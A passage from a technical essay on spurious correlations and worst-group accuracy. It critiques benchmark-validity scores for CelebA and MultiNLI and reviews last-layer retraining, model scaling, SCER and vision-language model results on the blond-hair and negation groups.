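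The same applies to CelebA. Suppose the appearance of a blond man's hair is four times as likely among blond men as among other men. By the earlier odds calculation, a standard model that uses gender gives "blond" a probability of 7.7%. Balancing only the labels would raise this to 32%, and balancing the groups would raise it to 80%. Going from the standard model to balanced groups contributes 2.35 to $K$, close to the reported average. Balancing the labels accounts for 1.44 of that, and it leaves gender as informative as before. MultiNLI's three labels are equally common, so balancing them adds nothing to its $K$.

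### The verdicts on CelebA and MultiNLI

Bell and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ERM failure (spread over groups) | 23.61 | 10.81 |
| Discriminative power (spread over methods) | 13.90 | 10.89 |
| K | 2.39 | −0.15 |
| Convergent validity | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| Best method | DFR | Group DRO |
| Worst-group accuracy of the best method | 87.8% | 75.6% |

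The paper's discussion states that MultiNLI does not satisfy the three requirements. According to the paper's summary, however, MultiNLI fails only convergent validity and satisfies the other two, ERM failure and discriminative power.

MultiNLI's discriminative power may be lower than Bell and colleagues report. In the SubpopBench results with known groups, the worst-group accuracies of nineteen methods have a standard deviation of 3.3 points on MultiNLI, compared with 17.9 on CelebA. Bell and colleagues reran the experiments with 22 methods and got nearly the same accuracy for group DRO, so some other methods must have done much worse in their runs. A single method with a worst-group accuracy of about 20% would raise the standard deviation from 3.3 to 10.9. They acknowledge that outliers can influence this measure.

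Convergent validity is the slope of a fitted line, so it is not limited to values between −1 and 1. For each pair of benchmarks $i$ and $j$, Bell and colleagues compute the correlation $r_{ij}$ between the methods' worst-group accuracies on the two. They then fit

$$r_{ij} \approx \alpha_i - \beta_i\,\lvert K_i - K_j\rvert$$

over all the other benchmarks $j$, and $\beta_i$ is the score of benchmark $i$. CelebA's 0.34 means that its correlation with another benchmark falls by 0.34 for each unit of difference in $K$. MultiNLI's −0.04 means that its correlation with other benchmarks hardly depends on $K$.

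### What MultiNLI was compared with

In a footnote, Bell and colleagues say that $K$ depends on the model, so values from BERT can't be compared with values from ResNet-50. Only one other benchmark in their set, CivilComments, uses BERT. MultiNLI therefore has only one allowed comparison, and a slope requires at least two. The score of −0.04 must come mostly from comparisons that Bell and colleagues rule out.

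CivilComments has the same problem, because nearly all the comparisons behind its convergent validity score of 0.30 are also with ResNet benchmarks. Bell and colleagues treat it as valid, but they exclude it from a later experiment because, with MultiNLI invalid, they have no suitable benchmark to compare it with.

The published SubpopBench accuracies allow a rough check. The next table gives the correlation of CelebA and MultiNLI with the other datasets, over the same nineteen methods:

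| Compared with | Correlation with CelebA | Difference in K | Correlation with MultiNLI | Difference in K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.38 | 1.07 | 0.38 | 1.47 |
| CivilComments | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| MetaShift | 0.40 | 2.21 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| NICO++ | −0.15 | 2.86 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| The other of the two | 0.46 | 2.54 | 0.46 | 2.54 |

Fitting a line to these five points gives a convergent validity of 0.27 for CelebA and −0.05 for MultiNLI, close to the reported 0.34 and −0.04. But without NICO++, CelebA's score falls to 0.05, hardly better than MultiNLI's.

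NICO++ is a weak basis for such a distinction. It has up to 360 groups with 50 test pictures each, so its worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several hundred noisy measurements. The full analysis includes further benchmarks that might make CelebA's score more stable, but it still fits each line to only about nine points, and the results table has no error margins. Bell and colleagues also set no minimum for a valid score, though they reject a score of 0.03 and accept MetaShift's 0.15.

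They tested whether their verdicts were useful in practice by choosing a method for each of nine datasets. Group DRO had the best average over all benchmarks, while ReSample, which draws equally often from each group, had the best average over the benchmarks they considered valid. ReSample beat group DRO on six of the nine datasets, but if the two methods were equally good, it would win on at least six about a quarter of the time by chance. On CelebA, ReSample did worse than group DRO, scoring 85.4% against 87.2%.

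Bell and colleagues also tried choosing the best method from the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. For CelebA this was CheXpert, and the chosen method reached 87.4%. That is 0.2 points above group DRO, a smaller difference than classifying one more picture of a blond man correctly would make.

### A negative K and the gain from group DRO

$K$ compares standard training with reweighting, so MultiNLI's negative $K$ is compatible with the large gain from group DRO. In SubpopBench, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.8% to 76.0%, while reweighting by group reached only 68.8%. Sagawa et al. and Idrissi et al. also found that reweighting by group made little difference on MultiNLI. A $K$ near zero fits these results, and it means only that equal group weights don't help much. Standard training may still have a problem to correct.

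Bell and colleagues also calculated $K$ with group DRO instead of reweighting. Over all their datasets and altered versions, the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.97. They conclude that the choice of method doesn't matter, but many of the points are versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, where both methods work well. Even with a correlation this high, MultiNLI's $K$ could change from slightly negative to slightly positive, and they don't list its value under group DRO.

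Even for group DRO, higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a positive $K$, because $K$ depends on the probabilities and not only on which label ranks highest. Suppose a standard model classifies 66% of a group correctly, giving the right label a probability of 90% in those cases and 20% in the others. A second model classifies 76% correctly, with probabilities of 90% and 6%. Their mean losses are 0.62 and 0.76, so $K$ is −0.14 although the second model is ten points more accurate. On MultiNLI, Yang and colleagues report that the calibration error, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, is 9.8 points for group DRO and 8.1 for standard training.

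The learning rate may also be a simpler explanation. Bell and colleagues give a single rate, 0.001, for the models behind $K$. This is a hundred times SubpopBench's default for BERT and ten times the highest rate in its search. A rate that high can prevent BERT from learning the task at all.

If BERT learned only how common the labels are, both models would give every MultiNLI label a probability of about a third, and $K$ would be 0. In CivilComments, about 17.5% of comments are abusive. A standard model that knew only this would give "abusive" 17.5%, while a reweighted one would give it 50%, so for a group of abusive comments

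$$K = \ln\frac{0.5}{0.175} \approx 1.05.$$

The reported values are −0.15 and 1.00, so this explanation fits both BERT datasets fairly well. The fit doesn't prove that training failed, because models that had learned the tasks could produce the same values, and the paper may describe the BERT settings incompletely. Bell and colleagues varied the learning rate and found that the resulting values of $K$ correlated above 0.9 with the originals. That check included CivilComments but not MultiNLI, and it used ResNet-50 for most datasets. Retraining the two MultiNLI models at a normal learning rate would settle the question.

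### How similarly the two datasets rank methods

The agreement between CelebA and MultiNLI can also be measured without $K$. When the groups are known, the correlation between worst-group accuracies on the two datasets is 0.46, slightly higher than the 0.38 between CelebA and Waterbirds. But with nineteen methods, a 95% confidence interval for the 0.46 runs from about 0 to 0.76. The correlation between the methods' rankings on CelebA and MultiNLI is 0.39.

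MMD, a method meant to make a network's features similar across groups, strongly affects these correlations. It scored only 24.4% on CelebA but about average on MultiNLI. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.62 between CelebA and MultiNLI and to 0.70 between CelebA and Waterbirds.

Several methods still change places, as these SubpopBench results show:

| Method | CelebA, worst group | Rank | MultiNLI, worst group | Rank |
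|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 90.4% | 1 | 68.5% | 13 (tied) |
| Group reweighting | 89.7% | 2 | 68.8% | 12 |
| Group DRO | 89.0% | 4 | 76.0% | 1 |
| LISA | 86.5% | 8 | 73.3% | 2 |
| Standard training | 62.6% | 14 | 66.8% | 16 |

LISA trains on mixtures of two examples, which may come from different groups. For this comparison, Yang and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the figures show the best each method could achieve. The top four methods on CelebA are within 1.4 points of one another, a difference of fewer than three pictures of blond men, so their order means little. On MultiNLI, group DRO leads DFR and reweighting by more than seven points.

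Yang and colleagues list CelebA under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but MultiNLI only under attribute imbalance, because few of its pairs contain a negation word. The distinction is partly a matter of degree. Normalized mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect correlation, is 0.11 for CelebA and 0.04 for MultiNLI, but their correlation coefficients are much closer, at 0.31 and 0.25 respectively.

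They also report that balancing the data for a network's final layer raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and 0 points on those dominated by attribute imbalance. This could explain why DFR does so well on CelebA and not on MultiNLI. But their default setting has no group labels, so they balance the classes instead, which changes almost nothing in MultiNLI.

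In that setting, worst-group accuracies on the two datasets are even less correlated, at 0.18 across seventeen methods. On MultiNLI, no method beat standard training's 66.4% by more than 0.4 points, while repeated runs of standard training had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The MultiNLI ranking is therefore little help in finding the best of these methods, although it does show that a few perform worse than standard training.

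*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes the related criticism that many popular benchmarks for performance on new kinds of data lack the harmful changes in spurious correlation they are supposed to test. According to the paper, this is why standard training often does best on them, and why models that are more accurate on familiar data are generally more accurate on the new data too.

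The SubpopBench methods allow a similar comparison if we leave out the method of Nam and colleagues, whose average accuracy is far below the others. Across the remaining eighteen, the correlation between average and worst-group accuracy is −0.50 on CelebA and 0.43 on MultiNLI. Methods that do better on the worst group thus tend to have lower average accuracy on CelebA, as expected if gender helps classify the other groups, but higher average accuracy on MultiNLI. General accuracy can't explain Group DRO's gain on MultiNLI, however, because its worst-group accuracy is 9.2 points higher than standard training's while its average is almost the same, at 81.1% compared with 80.9%.

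## The same groups with newer models and methods

Most of the results so far come from ResNet-50 on CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI. A newer network might have a smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy because it relies less on gender or negation words, or because it is better at judging hair colour and reading sentences. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by retraining only a network's last layer.

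### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier network has a feature extractor $e$, which turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers. For CelebA, the sum gives the log odds that the person is blond:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid x)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid x)} = w \cdot e(x) + b.$$

Standard training adjusts the extractor and the last layer together. Last-layer retraining, or DFR, keeps $e$ fixed and refits $w$ and $b$ on group-balanced held-out examples. Kirichenko and colleagues, who proposed it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), draw ten balanced samples, fit the layer to each and average the weights. LaBonte and colleagues follow a common protocol of retraining on half of the validation set and choosing settings on the other half. Half of CelebA's validation set contains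 about 91 blond men, so a sample balanced across the four groups has only about 364 pictures.

The odds calculation for CelebA shows how such a small adjustment can help. Suppose the extractor supplies two numbers, the logarithm $s$ of the evidence from the hair and an indicator $m$ that is 1 for men and 0 for women. With the group sizes in the training set, the best last layer computes

$$s - 1.14 - 2.73\,m.$$

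With balanced groups, the new layer computes $s$ alone. If a man's hair has an appearance that is ten times as likely among blond men as among other men, $s$ is 2.30, and the new layer raises his estimated chance of being blond from 17% to 91%. This works only if the extractor supplies $s$. A network that had learned to recognize gender but little about hair would still fail on blond men. Accuracy after retraining therefore indicates whether the features contain the information needed to predict the label, in a form that a weighted sum can use.

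Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained networks with several methods and measured worst-group accuracy before and after retraining the last layer:

| Training method | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | MultiNLI, before | MultiNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.0% | 89.4% | 67.5% | 72.6% |
| Classes reweighted | 46.1% | 88.3% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
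| Groups reweighted | 49.1% | 85.4% | 62.0% | 71.6% |
| Group DRO, full training | 66.3% | 90.4% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.6% | 91.1% | 73.5% | 73.3% |

On CelebA, retraining the last layer brings a model with standard training to within 1.2 points of group DRO with early stopping. The ResNet-50 had therefore learned to recognize blond hair on men, but its last layer weighted the features badly. Reducing the influence of gender accounts for only part of the 45-point improvement, because retraining on groups of equal size also removes the bias against the rare label.

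Long training also seems to lower worst-group accuracy mainly through its effect on the last layer. Without early stopping, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 24 points lower, but retraining the last layer almost eliminated the difference. Among ResNet-50s trained on CelebA with different weight penalties, the one with no penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO, early stopping and strong penalties help mainly by producing a better last layer, and hardly improve the features.

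The evidence for this conclusion is weaker on MultiNLI. Izmailov and colleagues got only 73.5% with group DRO, about four points less than Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues did. If those stronger models differed from a standard BERT only in the last layer, retraining that layer well should bring a standard BERT to about 78%, but retraining reached only 72.6%. BERT's standard features may lack something that successful group DRO training adds. Groups of equal size may also be a poor choice for fitting the last layer, as they seem to be for training the whole network. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that DFR doesn't always find the best last layer.

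Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, raise the related objection that a network can discard useful information before its last layer, so no reweighting of the final features will recover it. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

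### Architecture and pretraining

A better network alone does not close the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on the dataset in the standard way, with different architectures and pretraining. The highest worst-group accuracy was 51%, from a ResNet-101 with an average accuracy of 95.5%. A ConvNeXt XLarge had a higher average (96.2%) but a lower worst-group accuracy.

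After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with average accuracy across the 78 networks, and a ConvNeXt Large reached 92.2%. Better networks thus learned more useful features, but standard training did not weight those features well enough to improve accuracy on blond men.

Pretraining provides much of what a network needs for this task. Izmailov and colleagues took a ConvNeXt XLarge pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted only a new last layer to CelebA's validation images. The resulting model classified 88.3% of the worst group correctly, although its feature extractor had never been trained on CelebA.

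On MultiNLI, a better network closes much of the gap without any correction. Izmailov and colleagues compared BERT with DeBERTa, a similar but later language model. The last column of the next table shows the worst-group accuracy when they trained only the last layer on MultiNLI.

| Network | Average | Worst group | Gap | Worst group, layer retrained | Worst group, only last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
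| BERT-Base, no pretraining | 59.1% | 26.0% | 33.1 points | 45.4% | – |
| BERT-Base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 16.2 | 73.8% | 37.4% |
| BERT-Large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 14.0 | 76.6% | 34.4% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 8.5 | 82.3% | 58.5% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 9.0 | 84.8% | 61.8% |

On MultiNLI, both DeBERTa models with standard training have higher worst-group accuracy than BERT had with group DRO in any experiment described so far. Replacing BERT-Base with DeBERTa-Base raises worst-group accuracy by 14.3 points, while retraining BERT-Base's last layer raises it by 7.7. On CelebA, retraining the last layer added about 45 points, and no network with standard training scored much above 50% on the worst group.

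This suggests that many of BERT's errors on negated pairs occur because its earlier layers don't represent the sentences' meaning well enough, which correcting the last layer can't fix. As the train examples showed, "nobody" changes what the other words are evidence for, so a network must combine the words before the last layer can use them.

Izmailov and colleagues also trained a last layer to predict from the features whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. Worst-group accuracy on this task was 94.9% for BERT without pretraining, 83.6% for the usual BERT-Base and 68.3% for DeBERTa-Large. This may be because better models represent the word as part of the sentence's meaning and keep less of a separate signal for its presence.

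### Model size

The effect of model size depends on how researchers balance the classes. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues compared six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five of BERT, from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method for each dataset, larger networks generally did better on the worst group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept rising with size even among networks large enough to fit every training image. With unbalanced classes or an unsuitable method, larger networks did no better than smaller ones, or did worse.

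ResNets on CelebA were an exception. Balancing the classes raised their worst-group accuracy considerably but did not change how that accuracy varied with network size. So the benefit of a larger network on CelebA may depend on its architecture.

MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, and larger BERT models were much more accurate on its worst group. LaBonte and colleagues link this improvement to the fact that no model fitted every training pair. Part of it probably comes from greater general ability, since BERT-Large also has higher average accuracy than BERT-Base.

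LaBonte and colleagues also looked at how widely the features vary within each group. They measured the variance $\lambda$ in the direction in which a group's features are most spread out, and compared the minority and majority groups with the same label $y$:

$$\rho^{(y)} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{minority}}^{(y)}}{\lambda_{\text{majority}}^{(y)}}.$$

The ratio was at least 1 for every label in both datasets, except in one training run on CelebA's non-blond class. On CelebA, the label with the larger ratio also had the larger accuracy gap between its two groups. A group whose features are more spread out is harder to keep on one side of a boundary, so part of the gap may remain even when the layer gives gender the right weight. But the measurements show only that the larger ratio and the larger gap occur together.

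The variance of the features also affects how a last layer uses them. Training usually penalizes large weights, and a direction with high variance needs only a small weight to change the score. If $v_k$ is the effect on the score of moving one standard deviation along direction $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance in that direction, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

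The layer therefore favours high-variance directions, which may include the spurious attribute. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* removes this preference, without group labels, by rescaling the features so that every direction has the same variance. This rescaling significantly improved worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 on CelebA but not for BERT on MultiNLI. The paper suggests that negation may not be a simple, high-variance feature, and that a model may need it to recognize entailment.

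### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, propose a method called SCER that tries to improve the features themselves. It computes the mean features of each group. Differences between men and women with the same hair label define a spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and differences between blond and non-blond people of the same gender define a core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. Training then minimizes

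$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst group}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\,r_{\text{spur}}\lVert\Delta_{\text{spur}}\rVert - \lambda_{\text{core}}\,r_{\text{core}}\lVert\Delta_{\text{core}}\rVert.$$

Here $r$ measures how closely the last layer's weights point along a direction, and $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the size of the difference relative to the spread of the features. Each $\lambda$ sets the strength of its term. The objective rewards separating the labels and penalizes separating the genders.

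The next table compares SCER with other results for ResNet-50 on CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI. It gives average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second. Park and colleagues took the figures marked "Yang" from SubpopBench.

| Method | CelebA | MultiNLI | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCER (Park) | 92.7% / 91.4% | 80.4% / 76.8% | Yes | Settings follow SubpopBench |
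| Group DRO (Yang) | 91.4% / 89.0% | 81.1% / 76.0% | Yes | Test groups used to choose settings |
| Group DRO (Izmailov) | – / 90.6% | – / 73.5% | Yes | Yes, to choose settings |
| Last-layer retraining (Izmailov) | – / 89.4% | – / 72.6% | No | Yes, to fit the last layer |
| Standard training (Yang) | 95.1% / 62.6% | 80.9% / 66.8% | No | Test groups used to choose settings |
| Standard training (Izmailov) | – / 44.0% | – / 67.5% | No | No |

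SCER reduces the gap to 1.3 points on CelebA and 3.6 on MultiNLI. However, its lead over group DRO in SubpopBench is small. If blond men are the worst group for both methods, its 2.4-point lead on CelebA amounts to about four test pictures. ElRep, which limits the size of the final features, also scored 91.4% in Park and colleagues' comparison.

On MultiNLI, SCER's worst-group accuracy of 76.8% is slightly below the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO and the 78.0% that Idrissi and colleagues reported. Newer training methods have done little to raise BERT's worst-group accuracy, while changing from BERT to DeBERTa raised it considerably. Park and colleagues' comparison may be unfair to some of the other methods. ElRep and PDE (which starts with balanced data and gradually adds more) both averaged about 69% on MultiNLI, 12 points below standard training, which suggests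 that the settings did not suit them.

### Choosing a model with group labels

The whitening paper compares three methods of adjusting the last layer, which differ in how much group information they need from the validation set. DFR needs group labels for the whole set, both to balance the data and to choose settings. AFR fits the layer on half of the set without group labels, but uses them in the other half to choose settings. NeuronTune uses no group labels; it removes features with unusually high values on misclassified examples and chooses its settings by accuracy averaged over the class labels.

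DFR uses validation labels to help determine the last layer's weights, as well as to choose between finished models. Izmailov and colleagues point out that most group-robustness methods use the validation set only for tuning. A comparison that says only that both "use validation groups" hides this difference.

A method's apparent benefit can depend on how researchers choose settings. On CelebA, standard training has a worst-group accuracy of 44.0% in Izmailov and colleagues' experiment, where they did not tune it for the worst group, 62.6% in SubpopBench, and 79.7% with the wide search by Idrissi and colleagues. SCER's advantage over these baselines is therefore 47, 29 and 12 points. On MultiNLI, the corresponding baselines are 67.5%, 66.8% and 67.6%, so SCER's advantage is always between 9 and 10 points.

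Choosing settings on the test set adds a further bias. Suppose models trained with 20 different settings would each classify 88% of blond men correctly in the long run, and their chance errors on the 180 test pictures were independent. The best of the 20 would score about 92.5% on average. In practice, all the models are tested on the same pictures, so their errors are not independent and the bias is probably smaller. It could still exceed the differences between the leading methods on CelebA.

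Group labels also take more work to produce for CelebA than for MultiNLI. People have to judge the gender of the person in each CelebA picture, and the validation set has 19,867 pictures. For MultiNLI, a program can find the four negation words in any number of sentences with almost no human effort. Withholding group labels imitates a situation in which nobody has identified the spurious attribute, but in that situation nobody could use the attribute to choose settings either.

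### Image-text models without training on CelebA

An image-text model learns from pictures and their captions, and can classify a photograph without further training. It turns the picture and a description of each label into lists of numbers, then picks the label whose description is most similar to the picture:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \text{sim}\bigl(\phi_{\text{image}}(x),\,\phi_{\text{text}}(t_c)\bigr).$$

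Here $t_c$ is the description of label $c$, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair".

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters on the CelebA groups. A version of SigLIP, an image-text model trained on data collected by Google, had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 89.2%. That is close to group DRO's results, although the model used neither CelebA's training labels nor its group labels.

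Larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.48. The correlation between size and accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, was 0.68. But larger models also tend to differ in their training data and design, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in the size of the image network. The larger model had lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA in 16 of them, and the average change was a drop of 0.56 points. On ImageNet, the larger model was more accurate in 25 of the 26.

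For one family of models trained on the same two billion image-text pairs, worst-group accuracy was 83.3%, 84.4%, 78.9% and 87.6%, in order of increasing model size. Such large changes make any single comparison unreliable. The amount of training data correlated more strongly with worst-group accuracy, at 0.57. Models trained on DFN-5B, a filtered collection of image-text pairs, averaged 86.2%, while those trained on the 400 million pairs behind OpenAI's original CLIP averaged 70.6%, but these models also differ in other ways.

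An image-text model has not learned from CelebA's labels that only 2% of men are blond, so any link it makes between gender and hair colour must come from its original training data. The descriptions used for each label also affect the result, because different wording could move borderline pictures from one label to the other. Sarridis and colleagues used terms such as "golden" and "platinum blonde" for one label and a longer list, including "auburn" and "bald", for the other. Repeating the test with a wider range of sentence templates left the correlation with size almost unchanged, at 0.49.

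For CelebA, they report only worst-group accuracy, so the gap between average and worst-group accuracy is unknown. Their best score and those of the strongest trained networks all lie between about 88% and 92%. Disagreement about who is blond may limit all these scores, since two annotators disagreed on about 10% of pictures in the audit by Wu and colleagues. The trade-off between accuracy on blond men and accuracy on people who are not blond may also limit them.

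### Large language models on the negation groups

There seems to be no published evaluation of a current large language model on MultiNLI's six groups. The nearest evidence comes from smaller language models trained on MultiNLI. DeBERTa-Large, a stronger model than BERT, reaches 81.2% and halves BERT's gap without group labels. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, from 2026, also reports much higher worst-group accuracy with a newer version of DeBERTa than with BERT. Neither result shows how a large language model would do when only prompted with the two sentences and a question about them.

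In the version of MultiNLI by Sagawa and colleagues, the test pairs come from the dataset's published training and development data. A model trained on large amounts of web text may have seen these pairs with their answers, so its results on the existing groups would be hard to interpret.

Researchers could avoid this by writing new pairs with the same four negation words. With 500 pairs in a group, the standard error at 90% accuracy would be 1.3 points. Several people would need to check each label, because a strong model could lose more points to doubtful labels than to real mistakes.
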